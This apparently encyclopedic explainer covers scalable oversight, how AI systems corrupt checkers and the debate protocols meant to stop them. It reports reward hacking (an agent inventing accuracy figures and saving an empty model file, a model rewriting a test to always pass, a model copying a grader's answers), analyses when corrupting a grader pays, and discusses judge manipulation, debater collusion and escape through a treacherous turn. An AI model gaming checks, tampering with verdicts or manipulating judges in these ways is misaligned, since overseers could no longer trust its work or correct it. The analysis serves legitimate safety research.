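# When Corrupting the Checker Is Cheaper Than Passing the Check in AI Oversight

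## What does it mean to corrupt a checker instead of passing its check?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not produce, or fully check, alone. It is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning, the model (called the policy) produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Once the grader can no longer tell good work from bad, training stops pushing the model towards good work.

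Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. A developer trains a language model to go through hundreds of pages of a company's records and answer yes or no, for each of several laws, whether the company broke it. A legal expert could confirm the answers by reading everything, but that is far too expensive for a single training label. Suppose the model submits its answers with a long supporting memo, and the reviewer has one afternoon and can look up a handful of pages.

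The vocabulary comes from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science. The prover, here the AI, tries to get a claim accepted. The checker returns the verdict. It may be a person like the reviewer, a second language model (an "LLM judge"), a suite of software tests or a program that verifies formal proofs. A good checking procedure has two properties. Completeness means that a prover who honestly argues a true claim convinces the checker with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, whatever it does in the exchange, can convince the checker of a false claim except with small probability. In the main protocol of Guan and colleagues, that probability is one third. Their honest prover always succeeds, so the checker can lower the probability by running the procedure ten times with fresh random choices and rejecting if any run fails. A false claim then survives about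 once in 59,000 attempts.

People and language models do not meet such standards. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses relaxed versions. The honest prover's solutions must usually pass, and the checker must have a low false-positive rate, meaning that it accepts few of the wrong answers a prover finds with a limited amount of search. The second condition allows for answers that would fool the checker, as long as they are hard to find.

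In debate, the best-known proposal in the field, two AIs with opposed interests argue before a judge, and the theorems about debate treat that judge as a fixed source of answers. Such protocols are still mostly a research subject, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using one in production. But developers routinely train models on rewards from imperfect checkers, such as automated tests and LLM judges, and a model can learn to exploit the difference between what these checkers accept and what is good. The result, a high score on the training signal without the quality the signal was meant to measure, is called reward hacking.

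### Three routes to an undeserved "accept"

Corrupting the checker means getting an "accept" verdict by some means other than having the property the check is meant to test for. At least three methods can do this, and they need different defences.

One way to corrupt a checker is to exploit a flaw in how it reads its input. Suppose the reviewer's office runs software that confirms that every answer in the memo cites a page number. Invented page numbers will pass, because the software never opens the pages. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) records a real example, in a five-step machine-learning task that required a trained model and a report of its accuracy. An agent built on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, read the script that would check its submission and found that it only looked for three numbers in the report and whether a model file existed. The agent wrote down plausible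 numbers and saved an empty file. Its submission passed every automated check, and only a recomputation on hidden data revealed the cheating. LLM judges have stranger flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave one 2026 model a single punctuation mark as the "answer" to each of 471 mathematics problems, and the model graded it correct on 84.7% of them.

Persuading or misleading the checker is a separate route, in which the checker reads the work as its designers intended but the content leads it to the wrong conclusion. The memo might quote at length from the pages that make the company look clean and leave out the one contract that does not. Much of this needs no elaborate deception. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how human raters, who find complex answers hard to evaluate, tend to mistake length for thoroughness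 and prefer answers that agree with them. It also describes how models trained on such ratings grow wordier and more flattering. Kirchner and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They rewarded a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a small checker model rated as convincing. Over training, the prover's errors became subtler, and human judges working under time limits caught fewer of them, even though the prover had trained only against the checker model.

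The remaining route is tampering, which changes the process that produces the verdict, or the record of it, so that the content no longer matters. The AI in the example could open the reviewer's file and change "reject" to "accept". *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of reward-hacking examples, includes a number puzzle in which the model had access to the test file and replaced the verifying function with one that always reports a pass. The soundness theorems don't protect against this, because they cover anything a prover might say but not changes it might make to the checking process or its record. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own protocol, where the checker repeatedly restores the prover to an earlier saved state so that no answer can depend on questions asked after that state. The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes in outside storage that the restoration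 does not reach.

The borders between these categories are not sharp. Suppose an answer contains a line disguised as a system notice that tells the grader to return "correct". This is a weak attempt at persuasion if the grader is human, but it exploits a reading flaw if the grader is an LLM, because a language model takes in its instructions and the material to be graded as one stream of text. Wang and colleagues also draw the categories differently, sorting by what the model exploits: surface features of the answer, shortcuts in the reasoning, the evaluator's blind spots, or the environment around it. Only the last of these is tampering in the sense used here.

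Thaman counts six categories, and one of them, leakage, shows that whether work deserves to pass can depend on what the check is for. OpenAI's o3 model had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It came across the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. The list it submitted was correct, so the work deserved to pass if the check was meant to test the list, but not if it was meant to test whether the model can analyse logs.

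Tampering is probably the easiest of the three to prevent, at least in principle, because a developer can block the agent's access to the checking machinery. In Thaman's experiments, simple hardening of the environment, which included hiding the grader's files from the agent, cut the rate of exploits of all kinds by 87.7% without reducing task success. There is no comparable defense against persuasion, because the reviewer has to read the memo and the memo can contain misleading arguments.

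### Honest error

A checker can also be wrong without being corrupted. Suppose the model misjudges an ambiguous clause and reports its finding without slant, and the tired reviewer approves it. The approval is as undeserved as before, but nothing has steered the reviewer towards it.

A developer can estimate a checker's rate of honest error by testing it on a sample of ordinary work. That estimate doesn't apply to corruption, because the submissions then come disproportionately from wherever the checker is weak. Choosing the checker that is more accurate on ordinary work can mean choosing the one that is easier to fool. Lyu and colleagues compared a small judge with a version of it that other researchers had trained further. The further-trained version was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 0.979 against 0.933, but it accepted two well-known empty answers on 63% and 61% of problems, where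 the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

Training can also teach a prover to exploit a checker's honest mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training on rewards from a fixed automated checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Training maximises the probability of acceptance, so an accepted wrong answer counts as much as a correct one. They also prove that the complete training record (every prompt, answer and verdict) looks statistically the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. A monitor that sees only this record therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, and someone has to audit a few answers independently. Predictable mistakes on a recognisable kind of question are more worrying than random ones, because a prover can learn to aim for them and repeating the question does not average them out. UK AISI's *Computational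 Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error of this kind as a major problem for debate.

### When corruption pays

Several authors have the idea that a model cheats where cheating is the easier option. Wang and colleagues, for instance, write of models exploiting the dimensions on which the evaluator is easier to satisfy than the task. A simple inequality makes the comparison definite. The notation is this reference's own. Corruption pays when

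*sR − k − dF > pR − c*

Here *R* is the reward for an "accept", *s* is the chance that corruption obtains it, and *p* is the chance that honest work does. The costs of the two routes are *k* for corruption and *c* for honest work. The chance of detection is *d*, and *F* is the penalty that follows. (If detection also cancels the reward, that loss belongs in *s*.)

If the reward *R* is 100 and the checker accepts a trick 60% of the time, the trick earns 60 on average before any penalty. Honest work passes 15% of the time on hard tasks and 76% on easy ones, so it earns an average of 15 and 76. If both routes take the same effort, the trick is the better choice only on hard tasks. Honest work becomes the better choice there too if the expected penalty *dF* exceeds 45, or 0.45*R*. The penalty *F* must therefore exceed 90 if the developer catches half of all tricks, or 4,500 if the developer catches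 one in a hundred.

Assuming equal effort favors honest work, because reading hundreds of pages takes more effort than writing a confident memo about them. Once the effort of honest work exceeds that of the trick by 16, the trick is the better choice on easy tasks too. A soundness guarantee has to make cheating less attractive than honest work. If honest work succeeds 15% of the time, a protocol that lets false claims through one time in three is too weak, but running it twice lowers that rate to one in nine, which is low enough.

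The numbers are rounded from Lyu and colleagues, whose small policy solved 16.6% of a hard set of mathematics problems and 76.1% of an easy set before training. After they planted a range of tricks in the policy, it exploited the judge in 12 of 21 training runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. Thaman found a similar pattern in much larger models, some of which almost never cheated on the standard tasks but did so more often on harder variants. Both results are consistent with the inequality, but they support it less than they appear to, because Lyu and colleagues attribute their result largely to a detail of the training algorithm, which gives extra weight to a rare success among failures.

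Law and economics has an older version of this comparison. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2003) models a firm that can pay for safety precautions or skip them and subvert enforcement, through bribery, intimidation or delay, at a cost *X*. The firm subverts whenever the fine is larger than *X*. Suppose precautions cost 10 and inspectors catch half of the violators. A fine must then be at least 20 to make precautions worthwhile, and a fine of 20 works if subversion costs 30. If the firm doubles in size, precautions cost 20 and the necessary fine is 40, but subversion still costs 30, so no fine works. Higher stakes therefore favour subversion in this model, because harm and the cost of compliance grow with the firm while the cost of subversion does not. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that the economist Gary Becker's remedy, to catch few offenders and punish them very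 heavily, can backfire because larger fines give firms more reason to subvert enforcement. Similarly, the penalty of 0.45*R* deters only if corrupting whatever detects and punishes the trick costs more than the penalty.

A firm's managers can compare a fine with a bribe, but nobody makes that comparison in ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy produces some outputs more often than others, the checker accepts some of them, and the update makes the accepted ones more frequent. A trick has no influence on training until the policy produces it, however much reward it would earn. When Lyu and colleagues sampled their policy before altering its behavior, only 19 of 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 families of tricks they were tracking. Three training runs from an unprimed policy, against the judge that was easiest to fool, ended after 300 steps without any exploitation, even though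 the tricks would have worked and most were no more than a line long. During training, a low *k* therefore means that the training process finds a trick early, not that the trick takes little effort. How early it is found depends on how often the untrained policy produces it and how often the checker accepts it.

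## What do the debate theorems prove, and what do they assume about the judge?

The debate theorems assume that the dishonest AI always finds the best argument available, whereas in ordinary training a policy exploits a weakness only after stumbling on it. They prove that, for a very large class of problems, an honest opponent can still win before a judge much weaker than either AI, as long as the judge gives the same answer to a given question no matter who asks it.

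### How a dispute narrows to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AIs. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Go gives some reason to believe this, because a novice who can't tell whether a champion's move is good can still watch two champions finish the game and count the score.

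To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a fixed algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, *H* can answer the questions in the class P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. If one AI, Alice, proposes a solution and *H* only checks it, the class grows to NP, where solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If a second AI, Bob, can reply to Alice's proposal, *H* can settle whether Alice has a move that beats every reply. Each further turn lets *H* settle questions with one more alternating move.

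If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, a result usually written DEBATE = PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Examples include perfect play in turn-limited Go and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play by the debaters produces the correct answer. Conversely, every problem that such debates can solve is in PSPACE, because a computer can search the tree of possible debates one line at a time and reuse its memory.

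Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to split the claim in half. She says that there are four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob disputes the second half.
2. Alice says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and that there are two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second half.
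3. Alice says that 12 to 13 contains one prime and 14 to 15 contains one. Bob disputes the second half.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge notes that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The two halves must add up to the total in dispute, so if the total is false, at least one half is false and Bob can pick it. Each round halves the range, so a debate over all numbers of up to 100 bits, roughly 10<sup>30</sup> of them, takes 100 rounds. The judge has to do some addition and test one number for primality.

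Alice could have put the extra prime at 9 or at 4 and led the debate there instead, though with a perfect judge the choice makes no difference.

### Judges who disagree with one another

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and two assumptions make them hard to apply to real AIs and people. The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, because Bob has to know the number of primes in every range Alice might name. It also requires every step to have one definite answer. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose random events that each look plausible but together are extremely improbable.

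In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed both problems. Because nobody can write human judgement down as a program, they model it as an oracle, which takes a question and returns yes or no in one step. The most famous theorems about checking a single untrusted prover become false once the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle, but adding a second prover with opposed interests restores the guarantee.

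In the simplest protocol, the oracle always answers the same question the same way. The task is a plan of *T* steps, some mechanical and some requiring judgement. Alice writes out the result of every step, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the plan once, and wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge do little work.

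Real judges disagree, so the main protocol gives each question a probability of "yes". The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning, where one instruction is to exclude any study with clear methodological flaws. Raters might split three to one on a particular study. Alice claims that the plan, carried out with human answers, ends in "yes" with probability at least two thirds. Bob says that the probability is below one third. They go through the plan step by step:

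1. Alice states the probability that this step comes out "yes", given the earlier results it depends on. For the disputed study she might say 3/4.
2. Alice and Bob draw the result by a joint lottery. Each obtains a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The step comes out "yes" if the sum is no larger than the probability Alice stated.
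3. Bob may abort the debate. An honest Bob does so if his own estimate differs from Alice's by 1/(2*d*) or more, where *d* is a number fixed in advance.
4. If Bob aborts, the judge collects *r* independent human answers on this one step. Bob wins if the share of "yes" differs from Alice's figure by 1/(4*d*) or more, and otherwise Alice wins.
5. If Bob never aborts, the result of the last step is the verdict.

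The lottery prevents hand-picked chance events, because the sum is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as one of the two numbers is truly random. The number *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, where *K* measures how sensitive the plan is to human answers. If the probability of every answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than *K*δ. Misstatements too small for Bob to catch reliably are below 1/*d*, so together they can shift the probability of a final "yes" by at most 1/150. An honest Alice with a true claim wins against any opponent with probability at least 3/5, and a false claim gets past an honest Bob with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these two probabilities.

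The number of human answers after an abort is

*r* = 192 *d*² ln 100

The number of answers, *r*, does not depend on *T*, which is why the paper describes the amount of human judgement as constant for a fixed *K*, but that constant can be large. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and *r* is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers to one question. The share of "yes" answers then has to match Alice's figure to within 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points. With *K* = 10, *r* rises to about 2 billion.

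Most plans take less human effort without a debate. Someone could carry out the plan once with human answers, which takes at most *T* of them and gives the right result with probability above 2/3. At *K* = 1, the debate therefore saves human effort only for plans of more than about 20 million steps. The constants in the proof are loose, and a sharper textbook bound (Hoeffding's inequality) reduces 19.9 million to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs, with different constants, and they advise readers to trust those. The theorem shows how human effort scales and should not be used to estimate the exact amount needed.

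### Flaws that nobody can find

In this protocol, Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person could check. The halving game is far less demanding, because she gives details only of the part that Bob disputes. But in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a flaw in that kind of debate, called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with another example about primes. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is composite, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so he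 guesses. Alice splits the range he chose, and he guesses again, until only one candidate is left. The judge tests it, finds that it does not divide the number, and rules for Alice.

Every answer the judge gave was correct, but the verdict was still wrong. A more careful or less corruptible judge would have made no difference. In the debate experiments Barnes reported, the problem also arose without anyone planting it.

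In the 2025 protocol, Alice, now called the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice can then pick a subclaim and bet that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or she can decline to bet. If she bets, she gains the size of Bob's error when she has the direction right and loses the same amount when she has it wrong. The debate continues inside the subclaim she picked.

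Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can call each one 90% likely. If Alice bets that one of these figures is too high, she gains 0.9 with probability 0.1 and loses 0.1 with probability 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. To profit on average, she has to know something that Bob's figures leave out. The proof shows that an honest Bob can always find figures that Alice cannot tell from the truth on average. The proof assumes Bob has more computing power than Alice, and the gap includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a million.

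In every round but the last, the bet compares Bob's figure with the value implied by his own figures for the next layer of subclaims. A human answer settles the bet only in the last round. The stakes grow from round to round so that an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob's figures finally prove wrong. The growth factor depends on ε, a tolerance for errors in Bob's figures. In the main theorem it is 8/ε, so at ε = 0.1 the stakes are 80 times higher in each round than in the one before, and the single human answer at the end determines about 99% of all that Alice can win or lose.

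The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability changes by less than ε/2. Many sound arguments aren't stable. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims to all be true, lowering each from certainty to 90% lowers the conclusion to 35%, so Bob can defeat the argument by being slightly doubtful about everything. The same doubts would hardly change the probability of a conclusion backed by the majority of a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

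Stability matters only for completeness. Without it, an honest Alice may lose a debate she deserves to win, but a dishonest Alice still gains almost nothing. The obvious way to get stability is to support each claim with many pieces of evidence and combine them by voting. Soundness then depends on the pieces being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

### Checking a single prover

All these protocols need an honest opponent of roughly equal ability. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked whether one untrusted prover could be enough for the judge. An earlier theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules this out in general. If a result depends on every one of many unpredictable oracle answers, the judge has to check them all and saves no work.

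Chen and colleagues avoid this problem mainly by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover who wants a false result then has to falsify more than that fraction, and random spot checks will probably find a false answer. In their most efficient protocol, the prover first commits to a complete list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. The prover then uses a standard cryptographic method to show that the computation gives the claimed result if those answers are right. Finally, the judge picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions. With ε at 1%, that is 200 questions, and a false result passes the spot checks about 13% of the time. The fingerprint only binds provers with limited computing power. The paper also has protocols that hold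 against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the judge.

A single question is enough when a low-degree polynomial can represent the oracle, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. A database can be represented this way, but there is no known way to do the same for human judgement, so robustness is the more relevant assumption.

Guan and colleagues keep the robustness assumption but replace the fingerprint with rewinding, which returns the prover before each question to the moment just after it fixed its list. This works against provers with unlimited computing power. At ε = 1%, 180 spot checks suffice for an error probability of one third. In a test where an image classifier stood in for the human, one computation consulted the classifier 67 million times, and the judge asked a median of 80 questions at an error probability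 of about one in a trillion. This was an easy case because the computation was a plain majority vote. The judge could have estimated the result by sampling, without any prover, and overturning it would have required changing about 30% of the answers.

No one yet knows how many real tasks are robust in this sense. Taking the majority answer from several people can make a task more robust, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but a long chain of deductions is not robust at all if every step matters. Their model also requires the judge to have a description of the computation, so the method doesn't cover tasks that no human knows how to specify.

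### Where the human answer enters

Each protocol consults human judgement at one identifiable point and makes an assumption about the answer it gets there.

| Protocol | What reaches the judge | Assumption about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | The record of the debate, which ends in one small step | A fixed algorithm, suited to the problem, gives the verdict |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | The step at which Bob aborts, with the earlier results it depends on | Each answer is an independent draw, with a probability that the question alone determines |
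| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | The piece of the argument left after the last split | Each piece has one fixed answer |
| Single-prover proofs (2026) | Randomly chosen entries from the prover's list, or one random point for a polynomial oracle | Each question has one fixed answer |
| Rewindable proofs (2026) | Randomly chosen entries from the prover's record | Each question has one fixed answer, whatever the judge asked before |

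In the four oracle protocols, the exchange can influence which question the human receives but not how the human answers it. Guan and colleagues build this into their definition of an oracle, which is a fixed function whose answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries. In the 2018 theorem, *H* does take all the debaters' statements as input, but no statement can change the rule that *H* applies to them. With a real person, reading a hundred clever statements could change how they judge those statements.

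The oracle model also hides a form of corruption. The theorems define the correct result as whatever the plan produces with the oracle's answers. If Alice words a question so that it misleads everyone who reads it, the answer still depends only on the question, so the misled answer counts as correct in the model. Describing corruption requires distinguishing the answer people would give without manipulation from the one they do give.

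Rewinding the judge can't restore the assumption either. A developer can return a model to a saved state, but can't return a person to their state of mind before they read the argument. Giving each question to a new person comes close and prevents earlier questions from affecting later answers, but it doesn't help if the new person has the same weaknesses as the last one.

### What follows if the judge can be corrupted

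The derivation below is original to this reference. It drops the assumption that the judge's answer is fixed for the simplest protocol, in which Alice writes out *T* steps, Bob names one, and the judge checks it. Let *q<sub>j</sub>* be the probability that Alice can get the judge to confirm step *j* when it is false. The judge answers correctly on true steps.

Suppose that Alice has a record that ends in a false result and is wrong only at step *j*. If Bob names step *j*, Alice wins with probability *q<sub>j</sub>*. If he names any other step, that step is true and she wins for certain. Whatever Bob does,

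Pr[false claim accepted] ≥ *q<sub>j</sub>*

This bound does not depend on the length *T*. Debate can reduce a million-step plan to one question, but if the judge is corruptible on that question with probability 5%, the whole plan is corruptible with probability at least 5%. The same reasoning applies to the halving game, where Alice can make one half of every split true. The game gives Bob no way to warn the judge, though Irving and colleagues suggest such warnings as a defence.

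If a false claim has a probability *q* of 5% of passing one debate, requiring it to pass two lowers that probability to 0.25% only if the attempts succeed or fail independently. If *q* instead expresses a developer's uncertainty about whether the judge has a certain blind spot, the probability stays at 5% after any number of debates.

Alice can choose where to place the falsehood, so she will put it at the step where *q<sub>j</sub>* is largest, among the steps that can change the result. Imagine a debate over exactly how many of a million contracts contain an unfair term, in which Alice overstates the number by one. After twenty halvings, the judge reads a single contract. Suppose Alice can always get this judge to call ten particular harmless contracts unfair, and the judge is reliable on all the rest. The judge is corruptible on only one contract in 100,000, but Alice wins every time by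 falsely claiming that one of those ten is unfair.

Longer computations can therefore be worse, because they give Alice more places to choose from. If one question in 10,000 is corruptible, and these are scattered at random, a plan with 100 decisive questions has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. With 10,000 decisive questions the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is nearly certain.

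Bob's choice of step helps only if a lie needs more than one false step. He can then name the false step on which the judge is hardest to corrupt, provided that he knows which one it is. Alice's best chance of success is therefore

max over false records of ( min over the false steps *j* in that record of *q<sub>j</sub>* )

Robustness would be valuable in a debate. Suppose a false result requires more than 1% of the human answers to be false, and Alice can corrupt the judge on fewer than 1% of the questions. Then every false record contains a false step on which she can't corrupt the judge. Without Bob, random spot checks would find such a step only by luck. If Alice can corrupt the judge on more than 1% of the questions, she may be able to confine all the false answers to those questions.

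In the protocol for judges who disagree, Bob has to predict human answers, so the effect of manipulation depends on which answers he predicts. Suppose a misleading phrase raises the share of raters who say "yes" by δ, and Alice states the raised share as her estimate. If Bob predicts what raters would say without the phrase, and δ is larger than 1/(2*d*), he aborts. The raters then confirm Alice's figure and she wins immediately. At *K* = 1, the phrase needs to sway only slightly more than one rater in 300. Collecting 19.9 million answers does not help, because all the raters have read the phrase. If Bob instead predicts the manipulated answers, he can let the step pass. By the definition of *K*, the false claim's chance of acceptance then rises by less than *K*δ, even if Alice manipulates every step.

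In prover-estimator debate, the same foresight has a different effect. Alice can win the largest bet of the debate if Bob does not anticipate a corrupted answer in the last round. If he anticipates it, she gains nothing from that bet, but his probabilities then follow what the judge will say, even where it is false. Alice's opening payoff depends on agreeing with Bob's first estimate of the overall claim, so it rewards the false claim to the extent that the corrupted answer affects that estimate.

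Testing a judge on randomly chosen questions gives little protection against any of this. If a developer tries to corrupt the judge on 10,000 random questions and fails every time, the developer can be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of questions are corruptible. But Alice needs only one corruptible question, and a computation with a million decisive questions could still contain 300.

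## Can the opposing debater protect the judge from manipulation?

Testing the judge in advance is unlikely to stop Alice from manipulating them, but Bob might. He reads everything she says, he is roughly as capable as she is, and he loses if she wins. In the formal protocols he can only name a step or abort, but in a debate in ordinary language he can also tell the judge that Alice is manipulating them.

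### The security argument of 2018

Irving and colleagues accept that a strong, misaligned AI might talk a person into something dangerous through text alone, which they call a "mind hack". They think one short sentence is unlikely to do this. If the rules keep every statement short, a mind hack takes many statements, so Bob can speak between them and win by pointing out what Alice is doing. Developers might also notice the first successful manipulations, for instance because a model that is learning to manipulate starts winning every debate in which it speaks first. That warning comes too late in a "treacherous turn", where the first successful manipulation already frees the model from control.

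The paper also raises a more general worry about why a developer might feel safe. The debaters may stay honest throughout training, or debate may be able to correct one that suddenly turns dishonest. If safety depends only on the debaters' honesty, a large departure from it would probably go uncorrected. Training alone could cause this. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and then forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, so the first to lie again wins. Having each agent also play against earlier versions of its opponent sometimes prevents this.

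A debater could also attack the software that runs the debate. Alice might change the environment so that the game is no longer zero-sum and both debaters win forever. Irving and colleagues reply that Bob could again win by reporting her, but his incentive to do so is weak. In an ordinary debate, Bob gets 1 for exposing Alice and 0 for letting her win. If he believes her attack will let them both win, he expects to get 1 by keeping quiet. That is better than reporting her, because a warning that the judge believes nine times out of ten would earn him an average of 0.9.

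Debate depends on the debaters having opposed interests. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance and the agents could agree on a consistent set of lies. Even under zero-sum rules, debaters may find ways to cooperate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) list this as a limitation of their debate experiments, which assume that the two sides oppose each other.

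### Is exposing a manipulation easier than carrying it out?

Bob can protect the judge only if exposing a manipulation is easier than carrying it out. This assumption resembles the 2018 paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it is stronger because a manipulation may damage the judgement needed to weigh Bob's warning. A judge who has only heard a lie can still weigh the refutation. Irving and colleagues offer some evidence for the claim about lies, but little about manipulation beyond their opinion about short sentences.

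The assumption that the opposing debater can protect the judge could fail even in ordinary argument as models improve. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, expect debates between better models to produce more accurate verdicts as long as the models' skill at refuting grows along with their skill at arguing. In their experiments, training a model to debate copies of itself made the judge more accurate.

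People discussing debate on AI safety forums have raised an objection based on an analogy with computer security. Some programs have a flaw called a buffer overflow, which lets an overlong message take control of the program as it arrives. A second message explaining that the first was an attack doesn't help, because the attacker already controls how the program handles it. If human judges have a flaw of this kind, even a good reply from Bob would come too late to protect them.

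A small calculation separates this problem from the judge's ability to recognise a warning. Let *h* be the probability that a manipulation takes hold before Bob can reply, and *w* the probability that a judge who is still able to listen accepts his warning. If an unanswered manipulation always works, then

Pr[manipulation succeeds] = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *w*)

With *h* at 5% and *w* at 90%, Alice succeeds 14.5% of the time. Even if the judge accepts every genuine warning, she still succeeds 5% of the time. Short statements can lower *h*, while a better opponent or a better-trained judge can raise only *w*.

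Warnings also give a dishonest debater a new move. If Alice is losing, she can claim that Bob is manipulating the judge and that the judge must stop reading his arguments at once. The judge can't safely ask Bob for his side, because reading his reply would be dangerous if Alice were right. One proposed rule is to end the debate after such an accusation and pick the winner at random, giving the accuser a 25% chance of winning. But then a debater who does manipulate the judge still wins 75% of the time when an honest opponent reports it.

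No other percentage solves the problem. If the accuser wins with probability *a*, a dishonest debater can accuse falsely and win with probability *a*, or manipulate the judge and win with probability at least 1 − *a*. At least one of these probabilities is always 50% or more, whereas the protocol for judges who disagree lets a false claim through at most 40% of the time. Discarding every debate that contains an accusation would stop the dishonest debater from winning, but it would also let that debater block any verdict it dislikes by making an accusation.

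The judge could instead require the accuser to explain the alleged manipulation, then rule on the explanation. This is sensible when an explanation can undo the manipulation's effect. But the same judge must then assess the accusation like any other claim, and the dishonest side gains whenever the judge dismisses a genuine warning or upholds a false one.

### Where a warning reaches the judge

How much a warning helps depends on the kind of corruption. Bob is most useful against misleading arguments. If Alice's memo leaves out the one incriminating contract, Bob can point to the page, and the reviewer can check it in a minute.

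Lies are easy to expose here because neither side can forge the page. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game with the same property. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who can't see it, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to call it something else, such as a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above and below the spot, and Bob needs another lie to cover that. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. They report that in informal play, lying was extremely difficult against an opponent who knew the game. Many disputes about values or forecasts have no comparable evidence that one side could reveal to settle them.

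When Alice exploits a flaw in how the checker reads its input, Bob can help only if the checker reads what he writes. Software that only confirms that each answer cites a page number won't process his objection that the page numbers are invented. An LLM judge normally receives the whole transcript before it gives a verdict, so it at least gets Bob's objection in time. However, Bob can try to exploit the same flaw, and if Alice can fool the judge with a fake system notice, he may be able to as well.

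Bob would mostly miss tampering, because he sees the statements in the debate but not Alice's edit to the file that stores the verdict. He could report the edit only if he had access to the system's logs and a way to reach the developer that Alice had not also altered.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network they had trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. They did not train it further during the debates.

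In the debate, both players saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time, for a total of six or four, and could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. The judge then favoured whichever of the two digits its network scored higher. Both players chose their moves with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations per move against the actual judge.

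| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change the claim | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment accounts for much of the improvement because it makes the liar defend one digit throughout the game. Without it, the liar can adapt to the pixels already revealed and wins if the judge ends up preferring any wrong digit. The test was still hard for the honest player, who had to beat all nine possible lies in separate games to count as the winner on an image.

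Speaking last also helped. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of games when the liar moved first, but only 67.4% when the honest player moved first. Commitment reduced the difference to three percentage points.

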